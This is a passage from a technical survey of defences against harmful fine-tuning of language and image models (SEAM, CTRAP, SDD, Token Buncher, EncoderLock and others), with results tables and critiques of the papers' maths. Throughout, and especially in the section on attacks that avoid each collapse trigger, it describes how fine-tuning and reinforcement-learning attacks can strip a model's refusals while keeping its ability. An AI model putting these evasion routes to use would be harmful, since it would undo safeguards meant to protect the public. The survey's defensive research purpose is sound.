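
Wang and colleagues list eleven standard attacks on Llama-2-7B, including the five in the table, and none compromised the SEAM model by the paper's criterion. Two of the six not in the table were much stronger versions of the main attack, which fine-tuned every weight with AdamW on 10,000 examples.

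The remaining four attacks are less informative. Two used LoRA on 10,000 examples, at learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $1\times10^{-4}$. Afterward, the SEAM model had harmfulness scores of 5.1 and 6.4 and benchmark averages of 48.6 and 47.7, so it neither became harmful nor collapsed. But people usually run LoRA at higher rates than full fine-tuning, and the paper has no scores for an undefended model under these two attacks. The last two attacks replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent at the same rates. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradients, which are usually tiny, so at these settings it might barely change any model.

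RepNoise was among the rival defences in the main test, most of which failed at high learning rates. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments on Llama-2 and Qwen models in which RepNoise was the only method that kept harmfulness low in every attack setting. Wang and colleagues call it vulnerable to large learning rates and larger harmful datasets. How well a defence performs evidently depends a good deal on who chooses the attacks, and SEAM's main results also come from its inventors.

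### Which term causes the collapse

Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn and repeated the attacks. Without the opposition term, benchmark scores barely changed at any learning rate, so this term causes the collapse. Without the unlearning term, the model still lost ability under attack, but less of it, which fits the idea that unlearning lengthens the attack and gives the damage more time to build up. Without the refusal term, the model scored close to chance on the benchmarks, probably because the unlearning had spread from harmful answers to everything else.

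A second experiment kept all three terms but varied $\beta$, the weight on the opposition term. It shows more clearly what each of the two kinds of protection contributes. Each cell shows harmfulness, then the benchmark average.

| $\beta$ | Before attack | After attack at $5\times10^{-5}$ | After attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.5 / 50.9 | 3.3 / 48.7 | 67.5 / 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 / 51.3 | 3.1 / 43.1 | 0.0 / 25.1 |
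| 0.01 (standard) | 3.8 / 50.9 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 0.2 / 25.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 / 48.4 | 4.3 / 42.6 | 1.5 / 24.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 / 46.1 | 3.0 / 42.3 | 0.0 / 25.5 |

In the first row, the opposition term is almost absent. The model still resisted the weaker attack and kept nearly all its general ability, which suggests that unlearning and refusals account for most of the resistance at moderate learning rates. They failed at the higher rate, where harmfulness reached 67.5 and the benchmarks were at 47.3, so the attacker got a harmful and capable model, much as with the rival defences. When $\beta$ was ten times larger, the same attack made the model collapse completely.

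Raising $\beta$ above 0.001 brought no further protection and eventually reduced general ability. At $\beta = 1$ the model had lost almost five benchmark points before any attack. The weight on refusals, $\alpha$, mattered much less. Values from 0.01 to 5 all gave a benchmark average between 48 and 51 before the attack and between 24 and 26 after the stronger attack. This is a little surprising, because dropping all the refusals ruined the model.

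The choice of harmless data also made little difference. Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 4,000 mathematics problems from MathQA. Under the five attacks in the main test, harmfulness stayed between 0.0 and 9.4, and the benchmark average fell from 50.8 to 47.1 at the lowest learning rate and to 25.4 at the highest. Even when harmful gradients are opposed only to those of mathematics problems, the model fails at science questions and sentence completion after harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning must therefore damage something that all these tasks share.

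### The cost to permitted uses

Unlike Deng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested whether legitimate users could still fine-tune the protected model on harmless tasks. They used four: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News), solving arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren (GSM8K), and answering general requests, with the answers rated for quality (AlpacaEval).

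| Test | Original model | SEAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, no fine-tuning | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| SST-2, after fine-tuning | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| AG News, after fine-tuning | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| AlpacaEval, after fine-tuning | 40.4 | 43.7 |

SEAM lowered benchmark scores by less than a point. After fine-tuning, the SEAM model did better than the original on some tasks and worse on others. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where it solved about 8% fewer problems. It's hard to know whether this difference is meaningful without a measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

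Fine-tuning on MMLU questions in particular fields gave similar results. The SEAM model scored 43.3% in mathematics and logic, compared with 44.7% for the original, but scored slightly higher than the original in medicine (51.8% to 51.2%) and in law and politics (53.5% to 52.8%). The medical result is mildly encouraging for a hospital that wants to adapt the model, but answering multiple-choice anatomy questions is very different from writing about overdoses.

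Users who fine-tune on harmless data also need the model to keep its other abilities. After fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the SEAM model's benchmark average was 51.5, compared with 42.7 after fine-tuning on harmful data at the same rate. This test favours SEAM, because the defender had used Alpaca to define what counts as harmless.

Harmless data that looks harmful would be more likely to trigger the collapse by accident. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 2,000 sensitive but legitimate questions from OR-Bench, with answers from a newer OpenAI model. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which mixes safe questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones.

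| | Refuses safe questions: before, after | Refuses unsafe questions: before, after | Benchmarks: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24%, 14% | 100%, 90% | 51.6, 52.6 |
| SEAM model | 16%, 8% | 100%, 98% | 50.8, 52.4 |

The SEAM model didn't collapse, and it refused fewer safe questions than the original before and after fine-tuning. It kept refusing nearly all the unsafe ones, while the original began to answer a tenth of them. The opposed gradients would help explain this difference, because harmless training should push a SEAM model away from harmful answers. It's less clear why a model trained on 4,000 extra refusals would refuse safe questions less often.

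This fine-tuning used LoRA, however, and the harmful LoRA attacks hadn't made the model collapse either. The result is reassuring for people who adapt models with LoRA, but it is less informative about fine-tuning every weight on sensitive material at a high learning rate, the conditions under which SEAM is most destructive.

### Newer models and the gap between refusal and collapse

Wang and colleagues also applied SEAM to four newer models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They tuned the defence's own learning rate separately for each model. The last two columns show harmfulness and the benchmark average.

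| Model | Benchmarks before and after SEAM | After attack at $5\times10^{-5}$ | After attack at $1\times10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1, 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9, 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8, 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5, 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 |

Of the four models other than Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B loses less than a benchmark point under SEAM, as Llama-2-7B does, but the other three lose more. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the four, loses 6.3 points before any attack. Part of the loss may come from teaching the models to refuse, since all four started out much more harmful than Llama-2-7B, and SEAM lowered their harmfulness scores from 26–38 to 6–7.

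Wang and colleagues describe the defence as consistently robust across these models, but two of the attacks succeed by the paper's own rule. Llama-3.2-3B at $1\times10^{-4}$ has harmfulness of 17.5 and a benchmark average of 40.4, and Llama-3.1-8B at $5\times10^{-5}$ has 12.6 and 35.5. Both successes are limited, because the attacker would have reached harmfulness of 77 or 78 on the undefended versions with far less damage to the models. The harmfulness of 52.5 for Qwen2.5-3B doesn't count as a success, because the model had collapsed and the classifier may have been reacting to stray words.

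SEAM leaves an attacker with nothing only if, as the attack gets stronger, the model collapses before its refusals fail. On Llama-2-7B, none of the five learning rates tested breaks the refusals without also collapsing the model. On Llama-3.2-3B, the refusals start to fail first. Harmfulness rises from 6.5 at $8\times10^{-5}$ to 17.5 at $1\times10^{-4}$, but the model collapses only at $2\times10^{-4}$, where its benchmark average is 25.7. The tests include no rates between $1\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$, and an attacker who tried them might find one that gives a more harmful model with much of its ability intact.

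## Other ways to make a language model collapse, 2025 to 2026

SEAM makes harmful and harmless gradients conflict at the released weights, but its objective doesn't control what happens later in an attack. Other defences from the same period trigger the collapse in other ways. CTRAP trains the model at a point one harmful step away from the released weights. SDD changes how the model answers harmful questions. Token Buncher defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own harmful answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

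### CTRAP: a collapse one step away

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP (Collapse Trap) for companies that fine-tune their models on data their customers upload. CTRAP changes the model only before that fine-tuning, so a developer could also apply it to weights before releasing them.

The method needs a loss that is low when the model has collapsed. Let $e$ be a fixed token, such as "error". For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y_1,\dots,y_T$ from an ordinary conversation, the loss is

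$$L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model minimises this by predicting "error" at every position, whatever came before. Applying the loss to the released model would ruin it, so CTRAP applies it to a shifted copy:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

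The retain term, $L_{\text{align}}$, is the ordinary loss on helpful answers to harmless questions and refusals of harmful ones. $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, so the expression in brackets gives the weights after one harmful fine-tuning step of size $\alpha$.

Suppose the released model gives "error" a probability of 0.0001 during an ordinary conversation. If the simulated step doesn't change this, the collapse loss is about 9.2, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 0.92 to the objective. If the step raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and adds 0.01. Training can therefore lower the objective while the released model still talks normally, provided that a small step in the harmful direction would make it repeat "error".

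Harmless fine-tuning should move the weights in other directions and so leave the trap inactive. But the formula includes no harmless fine-tuning step, so training does not test this.

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma2-9B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. They used 5,000 refusals, 5,000 harmful answers based on BeaverTails, and 5,000 helpful conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The attacker used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and made twenty passes over the data. In some attacks all the data was harmful, and in others the attacker hid harmful examples among film reviews from SST-2. The table shows the percentage of replies to 1,000 harmful questions that a classifier labelled harmful.

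| Attack on Gemma2-9B | Undefended | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 300 harmful examples | 43.8% | 2.5% |
| 500 harmful examples | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Film reviews, 5% harmful examples | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Film reviews, 25% harmful examples | 28.4% | 3.3% |

The smallest attacks are poor tests because they barely affected the undefended model. CTRAP made a large difference against the bigger ones. Average harmfulness across the five purely harmful attacks also fell on the other two models, from 34.2% to 10.4% for Llama-2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% for Qwen2-7B. Comparisons with rival defences need some caution because two unrelated methods, Vaccine and NPO, have identical scores in every mixed attack on Gemma2-9B, which looks like a copying error.

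These scores don't show that the models collapsed, because a working model that still refuses could also score low, and the main results include no test of general ability after an attack. One published reply does fit the intended collapse. When asked about swear words, the model wrote "There are no" and then kept repeating "error". But if the collapse deepened as the attack went on, harmfulness should have stayed low. Instead, on Gemma2-9B it rose from 2.5% to 11.3% between 300 and 500 examples.

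Yi and colleagues also plot the collapse loss during fine-tuning and take its sharp rise under attack as a sign that the trap has activated. By their formula, however, this loss should fall as the model starts predicting "error". They may instead have plotted the ordinary loss on conversations, which would rise.

The trap is sensitive to the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. In an attack with 100 harmful examples, harmfulness was 2.2% at the standard $\alpha$ of 0.1, but 12.2% when $\alpha$ was ten times smaller and 10.8% when it was five times larger. The standard settings gave 4.8% in a companion experiment, so small differences mean little, but the increases at the other two values are larger than this variation. A defender therefore has to guess roughly how far an attacker will move the weights.

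Legitimate users could still fine-tune the protected models. Averaged over the three models, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning was 93.7% on SST-2 and 84.9% on AG News, compared with 93.0% and 85.6% for undefended models. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, protected and undefended models both averaged 40.7%, but the protected Qwen2-7B scored three points lower than the undefended version, and the protected Gemma2-9B scored about three points higher.

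A later defence, *Antibody* (2026), also trains on a model shifted by a harmful step, but it teaches the shifted model to refuse rather than collapse. It then gives harmful examples less weight during fine-tuning, so the defender must control the attacker's training run.

### SDD: unrelated answers to harmful questions

*SDD*, or Self-Degraded Defense (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated text. A request for help bullying a child might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The idea is that an attacker who trains these answers away will also train away the model's ability to write good answers in general.

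The defender needs harmful questions but no harmful answers. Chen and colleagues took questions from BeaverTails and paired each with a random answer from Alpaca or a similar collection called LIMA. They used a second model to compare the meanings of each question and answer, and replaced the answer if the two were too similar, so that a question about bombs would not be paired by chance with an answer about chemistry. They then used the resulting 8,000 pairs for 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or special loss.

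The attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. For the original model, the share of replies with the highest possible harm rating rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%, respectively. For the SDD model, it stayed at 0%. SDD was less effective on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. There, the share was 15.1% before the attacks and between 15.1% and 21.2% afterwards.

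Chen and colleagues point out that a share of 0% doesn't mean the replies were harmless, because it counts only replies with the top rating. The SDD model's average rating before any attack was 2.14 out of 5, compared with 1.06 for the original, so the judge evidently rated irrelevant answers worse than refusals. A variant of SDD that adds a sentence of refusal before the unrelated answer refused explicitly more often and resisted attacks about as well.

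The table shows general ability on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. The harmless fine-tuning used ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 33.4% |
| SDD model, as released | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| SDD model, after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1% | 35.0% |
| SDD model, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3% | 13.8% |

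The base model followed the same pattern, with MMLU falling from 45.8% to 25.8% after harmful fine-tuning.

### Whether removing those answers should cause a collapse

According to Chen and colleagues, harmful fine-tuning makes the harmful answer $y_c$ more likely than the model's original answer $y_o$. They express this as maximising

$$\frac{r_c}{r_c + r_o}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\pi_*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}, \quad r_o = \frac{\pi_*(y_o\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_o\mid x)}$$

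where $x$ is the harmful question, $\pi_\theta$ gives the current model's probabilities, and $\pi_*$ gives those of the model the attacker wants. They conclude that the original answer becomes less likely. Since that answer was of high quality, they expect general ability to fall with it.

The formula is backwards, because its value falls as the attack succeeds. Suppose there are only two answers, and the attacker wants probabilities of 0.9 for the harmful one and 0.1 for the original, while the protected model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then $r_c = 9$, $r_o = 1/9$, and the expression is about 0.99. Once the attack has fully succeeded, both ratios are 1 and the expression is 0.5. Maximising it would therefore prevent the attack. The conclusion about the original answer is still correct, because probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total for the rest.

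The more serious gap in the argument is between making one answer less likely and reducing general ability. An attacker might make a coffee recipe less likely as a reply to a question about murder, but this doesn't make it less likely as a reply to someone who wants coffee. The formula covers only harmful questions. By the same reasoning, an ordinary chat model would also lose its fluency when fine-tuning removes its fluent refusals, but Llama-2-7B lost its refusals in the SEAM experiments and kept nearly all its general ability. If anything, harmful fine-tuning should teach an SDD model to follow instructions, since every example pairs a question with an answer that addresses it.

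Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem in which the language model is a simple classifier with some reliable features and some misleading ones, and fine-tuning blends the original model with one suited to the harmful data. It states that for some numbers of features, the blend has lower general accuracy than the original. The published proof ends with an inequality that can't hold, because its left side equals its right side plus several terms that are never negative. The theorem can still be proved, because an earlier condition in the proof is satisfied when the original model has 100 reliable features and 1 misleading one, the model suited to the harmful data has the reverse, and the two share no features. But the theorem shows only that fine-tuning can reduce general ability. It doesn't involve SDD's unrelated answers and applies equally to an undefended model.

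The mechanism could still work through weights that harmful and harmless answers share, so the case for SDD depends on its benchmark results. Chen and colleagues don't report the original model's general ability after the same harmful fine-tuning, or the attack's learning rate. These omissions matter because a harsh enough attack can damage any model. In the Token Buncher experiments, supervised fine-tuning on harmful data cut an undefended model's GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 33.2%.

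The harmfulness results also suggest that SDD often works without a collapse. Ten examples made the original model harmful but had no effect on the SDD model, and ten seem too few to destroy a model's general ability. In the published samples, the attacked model still gave irrelevant answers to simple harmful questions, so it may often keep responding the way SDD trained it to.

### Token Buncher: leaving reinforcement learning nothing to reward

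An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs harmful questions and a program that scores how harmful a reply is, but no harmful answers. The model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used this method to see how harmful its open gpt-oss models could become.

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this attack with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 4,000 BeaverTails questions and similar amounts of computing. Reinforcement learning raised the share of harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous questions, from 5.8% to 78.6%, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 89.2%. Supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate raised the harmful share to 65.5% but reduced GSM8K accuracy to 33.2%. At a learning rate ten times lower, it preserved GSM8K accuracy but raised the harmful share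 only to 30.0%.

The main attack used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several replies to each question and compares their scores. If the scores are $R_1,\dots,R_K$, with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, reply $i$ gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the harmful reply has an advantage of 1.7 and each of the others has −0.6. If the model writes the same refusal four times, all the scores are equal, so the attacker can't tell which reply to encourage.

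Token Buncher therefore makes the model's choice of each token nearly certain when it answers harmful questions. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a 99% to 1% split. Feng and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H}$, averaged over the replies, so cutting the entropy a hundredfold lowers this limit tenfold.

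Minimising entropy directly on a set of harmful questions didn't generalise well. On the 7B model, the share of harmful replies after the attack fell only from 78.6% to 42.5%, because the model's predictions were still uncertain on some of the attacker's questions. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too, rewarding the model for low entropy on 10,000 harmful questions. To preserve its other behaviour, they penalised changes in its predictions on 800 harmless questions.

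### The noise that should cause the collapse

Low entropy only makes the model hard to train. A second part, the Token Noiser, causes the collapse by changing the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

Suppose a refusal begins with "I", which has a probability of 0.99, while "Sure" has 0.009 and all other tokens share 0.001. If an attacker halves the probability of "I" and the remaining tokens keep their proportions, "Sure" rises to about 0.45 and the model often complies. The Token Noiser trains the model to give the refusal token 99% and spread the last 1% randomly over the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, halving "I" then leaves "Sure" with a probability of a few in a million, and about half the model's replies begin with an arbitrary token. Training draws new random proportions at every step, so they average out to an even spread, which also removes the useful ranking of the other tokens.

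Feng and colleagues alternated between the two parts for most of the 200 training steps. They then attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Harmful replies never exceeded 2% on either of two question sets.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO. WMDP-evil consists of questions about weapons and hacking, rephrased to make their harmful purpose explicit. The last two columns show general ability before any attack.

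| Defence | Harmful replies: before, after | WMDP-evil: before, after | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8%, 78.6% | 15.0%, 65.4% | 89.4% | 57.2% |
| CTRAP | 0.0%, 68.7% | 7.5%, 53.4% | 60.2% | 27.6% |
| SEAM | 6.1%, 71.9% | 14.4%, 53.3% | 36.4% | 47.1% |
| Token Buncher | 0.0%, 0.3% | 8.1%, 8.0% | 87.6% | 56.1% |

Token Buncher's low WMDP-evil score after the attack may only reflect refusals, though Feng and colleagues read it as a loss of harmful capability. The undefended model's score rose from 15.0% to 65.4% in about a hundred steps, so its low starting score can't have come mainly from a lack of knowledge. A general benchmark after the same attack would show whether the protected model collapsed or just kept refusing. Attacks that deliberately raise entropy provide better evidence of collapse. When the attacker rewarded uncertainty as well as harmfulness, the model's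 output drifted towards nonsense, and harmful replies stayed below 2%.

Feng and colleagues' figures for CTRAP and SEAM before any attack are far worse than the inventors' results suggest. Wang and colleagues found that SEAM lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores on their benchmarks by less than three points, and that it made Llama-2-7B refuse fewer safe questions. When Feng and colleagues applied SEAM to Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered only 59.6% of safe questions on XSTest, compared with 98.4% for the undefended model and 96.0% with Token Buncher. Feng and colleagues used default settings for the rival methods, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned SEAM's learning rate for each model, which could explain much of the gap. The benchmarks also differ, since GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution rather than choose between answers.

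Token Buncher left the 3B model as easy to fine-tune as before on two harmless tasks, one with supervised examples and the other with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. When harmful reinforcement learning followed either task, the model gave harmful replies less than 1% of the time.

### Attacks that don't trigger the collapse

| Method | Intended trigger | Attacks that may avoid it |
|---|---|---|
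| CTRAP | Movement in the simulated harmful direction, over a suitable distance | Reinforcement learning; steps much smaller or larger than the defender assumed |
| SDD | Replacement of unrelated answers with harmful ones | Very small attacks; harmful data mixed with ordinary instructions |
| Token Buncher | A shift of probability from refusals to unlikely tokens | Supervised fine-tuning; questions unlike the defender's |

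Reinforcement learning probably got past CTRAP and SEAM largely because it moved the weights too little to trigger a collapse. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a hundred steps at $10^{-6}$ move it by about 0.0001 at most. The weakest of SEAM's five main attacks, 250 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, could move a weight fifty times as far and still didn't make the model collapse. Reinforcement learning may also move the weights in a different direction, because it trains on the model's own replies rather than the written answers that both defences train against.

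Supervised fine-tuning avoids Token Buncher's main protection for a different reason. The attacker supplies the harmful answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one by chance. If the protected model gives the first word of that answer a probability near zero, the cross-entropy gradient for that word is close to its maximum size. The model's certainty therefore gives supervised fine-tuning a strong training signal, even though it leaves reinforcement learning without one. Supervised training also raises the probability of specific words directly, so it doesn't have to amplify the noise.

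Feng and colleagues attacked a model protected by Token Buncher with up to 2,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The model became more harmful only as its mathematical ability declined. Token Buncher may not have caused all of that decline, because supervised fine-tuning also damages an undefended model's mathematics, and they compared the protected model with an undefended one attacked by reinforcement learning alone. Adding 500 steps of training with SEAM's opposition term to the defense greatly increased the damage, even when the attacker used very little supervised fine-tuning.

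Unfamiliar questions also weaken Token Buncher. When the attacker trained on harmful requests disguised as role-play or invented scenarios, 14.1% of the model's replies to StrongREJECT were harmful. Adding a tenth of those disguised requests to the defender's data and training for another hundred steps reduced this to zero, but defenders can only train against disguises they know about.

An attacker could naturally try to avoid SDD's collapse by mixing in ordinary instructions, which would counteract any loss of the ability to follow instructions. In their harmful attacks, Chen and colleagues used only harmful data, so their results don't show whether this works. Training for longer is simpler, and Zloczower and colleagues included CTRAP and SDD among the defences whose models all became more harmful with longer training.

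## Blocking a domain without examples of the misuse, 2021 to 2025

Most of the defences described so far, including NTL, SOPHON and SEAM, train against samples of whatever they are meant to block. A developer who wants to prevent a misuse that nobody has tried yet has no such samples. Even when the misuse is known, collecting and labelling examples can be expensive or illegal.

Some methods need only unlabelled data from the blocked domain, some need a written description of the misuse, and some need only permitted data. With less information, it is harder to draw the boundary of the blocked domain so that it covers all of the misuse without also blocking legitimate uses that resemble it.

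### Labelled examples

In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a defence called EncoderLock with labelled data, with unlabelled data and with only a description. Readers can therefore compare how much each kind of information helps.

EncoderLock protects an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Some companies sell access to encoders, and customers train their own small classifier, or head, on the features. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker also trains a head, but on images from the blocked domain, and can't see or change the encoder's weights. This attacker is much weaker than the one in SOPHON, who can fine-tune every layer.

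The defence changes weights that matter much more to the blocked domain than to the permitted one. For each weight, it divides the size of the blocked loss's gradient by the size of the permitted loss's gradient. A weight with gradients of 0.4 and 0.01 scores 40, while one with gradients of 0.9 and 0.6 scores only 1.5, because changing it would also damage the permitted task. Each round adds the 100 highest-scoring weights to those already selected and adjusts them to minimise

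$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{perm}} + \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L_{\text{perm}}}{L_{\text{block}}}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 1000$. If the permitted loss is 0.05, raising the blocked loss from 0.5 to 2.3 lowers the second term from 4.6 to 3.1. That term can't fall below zero, so the objective doesn't need NTL's cap. After each round, the defender trains a new head on blocked data from random weights, so that the encoder doesn't learn to defeat only one particular head.

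With MNIST-M permitted and USPS blocked, a new head reached 94.7% accuracy on USPS digits using the original encoder and 17.8% using the protected one. On this pair and two others, the attacker did worse by using the protected encoder than by training a network from scratch.

Ding and colleagues ran the same attack on NTL and its 2023 successor, CUTI (compact untransferable isolation domain). CUTI also trains the classifier to fail on blocked images redrawn in the permitted style. These images fall between the two domains, and training the classifier to fail on them is meant to keep the boundary close to the permitted domain.

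CUTI and NTL did not stop an attacker who used a new head, with accuracy on USPS at 90.6% for CUTI and 77.3% for NTL. They also reduced accuracy on the permitted domain more than EncoderLock did. It fell from 94.2% to 66.6% with CUTI and 81.6% with NTL, compared with 93.5% with EncoderLock.

These results seem to conflict with the benchmark in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, where retraining the last layer on labelled photographs from the blocked domain left the accuracy of NTL and CUTI near chance. One possible reason is that the attacks replaced different amounts of the network. Ding and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as the encoder and the dense layers after them as the head, so their attacker may have retrained more than the last layer. They also used digits, which are easier to classify than photographs.

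### Unlabelled examples

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, adapted NTL to text and removed the need for labels in the blocked domain. Their classifier uses BERT as its feature extractor and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{perm}} + \beta L_{\text{domain}} - \lambda \min(c,\ \text{MMD})$$

The last term pushes the two domains' features apart, as in NTL. $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the loss of a second classifier that predicts a text's domain from its features. Lowering this loss makes the domains easier to tell apart.

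Nothing in this objective directly rewards wrong answers on blocked text. Zeng and Lu expect wrong answers anyway, because of a theorem from research on domain adaptation:

$$\text{error}_{\text{block}} \le \text{error}_{\text{perm}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + C$$

$d$ measures how different the two domains are, and $C$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Suppose the error on the permitted domain is 10%, $d$ is 0.2 and $C$ is 5%. The error on the blocked domain is then at most 25%. Raising $d$ to 1.6 raises that limit to 95%, but the actual error could still be 15%. Zeng and Lu therefore treat the expected failure on the blocked domain as a hypothesis to test.

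They used five text domains, each with roughly 70,000 training examples. Their method increased the MMD about tenfold and raised error on the permitted domain by about 1% on average. They report that the classifiers did badly on blocked text.

Zeng and Lu also want a way to restore access. They imagine an app whose ordinary users may query the model on some data, while paying members may query it on everything. Training two models would take twice the resources, so they give members a secret key. One version of the key is a randomly chosen prompt added before the text. Training moves the features of blocked text with the prompt towards those of permitted text, while keeping the features of blocked text without the prompt far away. The other version is an adapter, a small network that alters the text's numerical representation before it reaches BERT.

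According to Zeng and Lu, both keys restore access to the blocked domain. The released weights must therefore still contain most of the blocked ability, and anyone who obtains a key can use it. A prompt is particularly easy to share. The scheme is better suited to a hosted service than to a model with public weights, because the operator of a hosted service can keep the adapter private.

EncoderLock's unlabelled version tries to make blocked images hard to tell apart. The defender makes an altered copy of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. In a batch of $N$ images, let $z_i$ be the features of image $i$, $\tilde z_i$ those of its copy, and $\text{sim}$ their cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is

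$$L_{\text{cont}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_i)}{\sum_{j}\text{sim}(z_i,\tilde z_j)}$$

In a batch of four, if each image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to each of the others, the loss is about 0.29. If all the similarities are equal, the loss is about 1.39. EncoderLock replaces the classification losses in its objective with this loss, so training lowers it on permitted images and raises it on blocked ones.

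Ding and colleagues tested both versions on five digit datasets, using a VGG-11 encoder. They blocked each of the other four datasets in turn, and the table gives the accuracy of the attacker's new head, averaged over those four.

| Permitted domain | Original encoder | EncoderLock with labels | EncoderLock without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69.5% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| USPS | 77.1% | 15.1% | 20.3% |
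| MNIST-M | 83.3% | 20.7% | 40.2% |
| SVHN | 89.1% | 20.9% | 45.7% |
| Synthetic digits | 88.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Labels made little difference when the permitted digits were plain greyscale. On the three more complex datasets, removing the labels roughly doubled the attacker's accuracy. With SVHN permitted and synthetic digits blocked, the defence reduced the attacker's accuracy only from 97.0% with the original encoder to 94.0%. The unlabelled version preserved permitted accuracy slightly better on every dataset except MNIST, where the two versions were almost equal.

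### A written description

When a defender knows only the theme of the misuse, such as "military vehicles", EncoderLock uses GPT-4 to write ten prompts on the theme and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce 1,000 pictures from them. An existing vision network then compares the pictures from different prompts, and GPT-4 rewrites prompts whose pictures are too similar. For example, "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" both produced pictures dominated by a barrel, so GPT-4 replaced them. The defender then trains on the pictures as unlabelled examples of the blocked domain.

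Ding and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 encoder, with ImageNette as the permitted domain and real photographs of military vehicles as the blocked one.

| What the defender had | Military vehicles | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.6% | 96.6% |
| Labelled photographs | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 18.3% | 93.4% |
| A description, with GPT-4's refined prompts | 23.7% | 92.9% |
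| A description, with GPT-4's first prompts | 38.6% | – |
| A description, with prompts written by people | 41.8% | – |

Removing the labels reduced protection by about 7 points. Replacing the photographs with generated pictures reduced it by another 5 points with the refined prompts, but by 23 with the human-written prompts. Picture quality mattered about as much as the prompts. When Stable Diffusion ran for 5 steps instead of 50, accuracy on military vehicles rose from 23.7% to 46.3%.

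It isn't clear why the refined prompts worked so much better than GPT-4's first ones. Ding and colleagues think the refined prompts captured more general features of the theme, but the first list was already varied, and included a submarine, a stealth bomber and a "cyberpunk hoverbike". The comparison also needed real military photographs to show which prompts were best. A defender with only a description could check how varied the generated pictures were, but not whether they resembled the misuse closely enough to block it.

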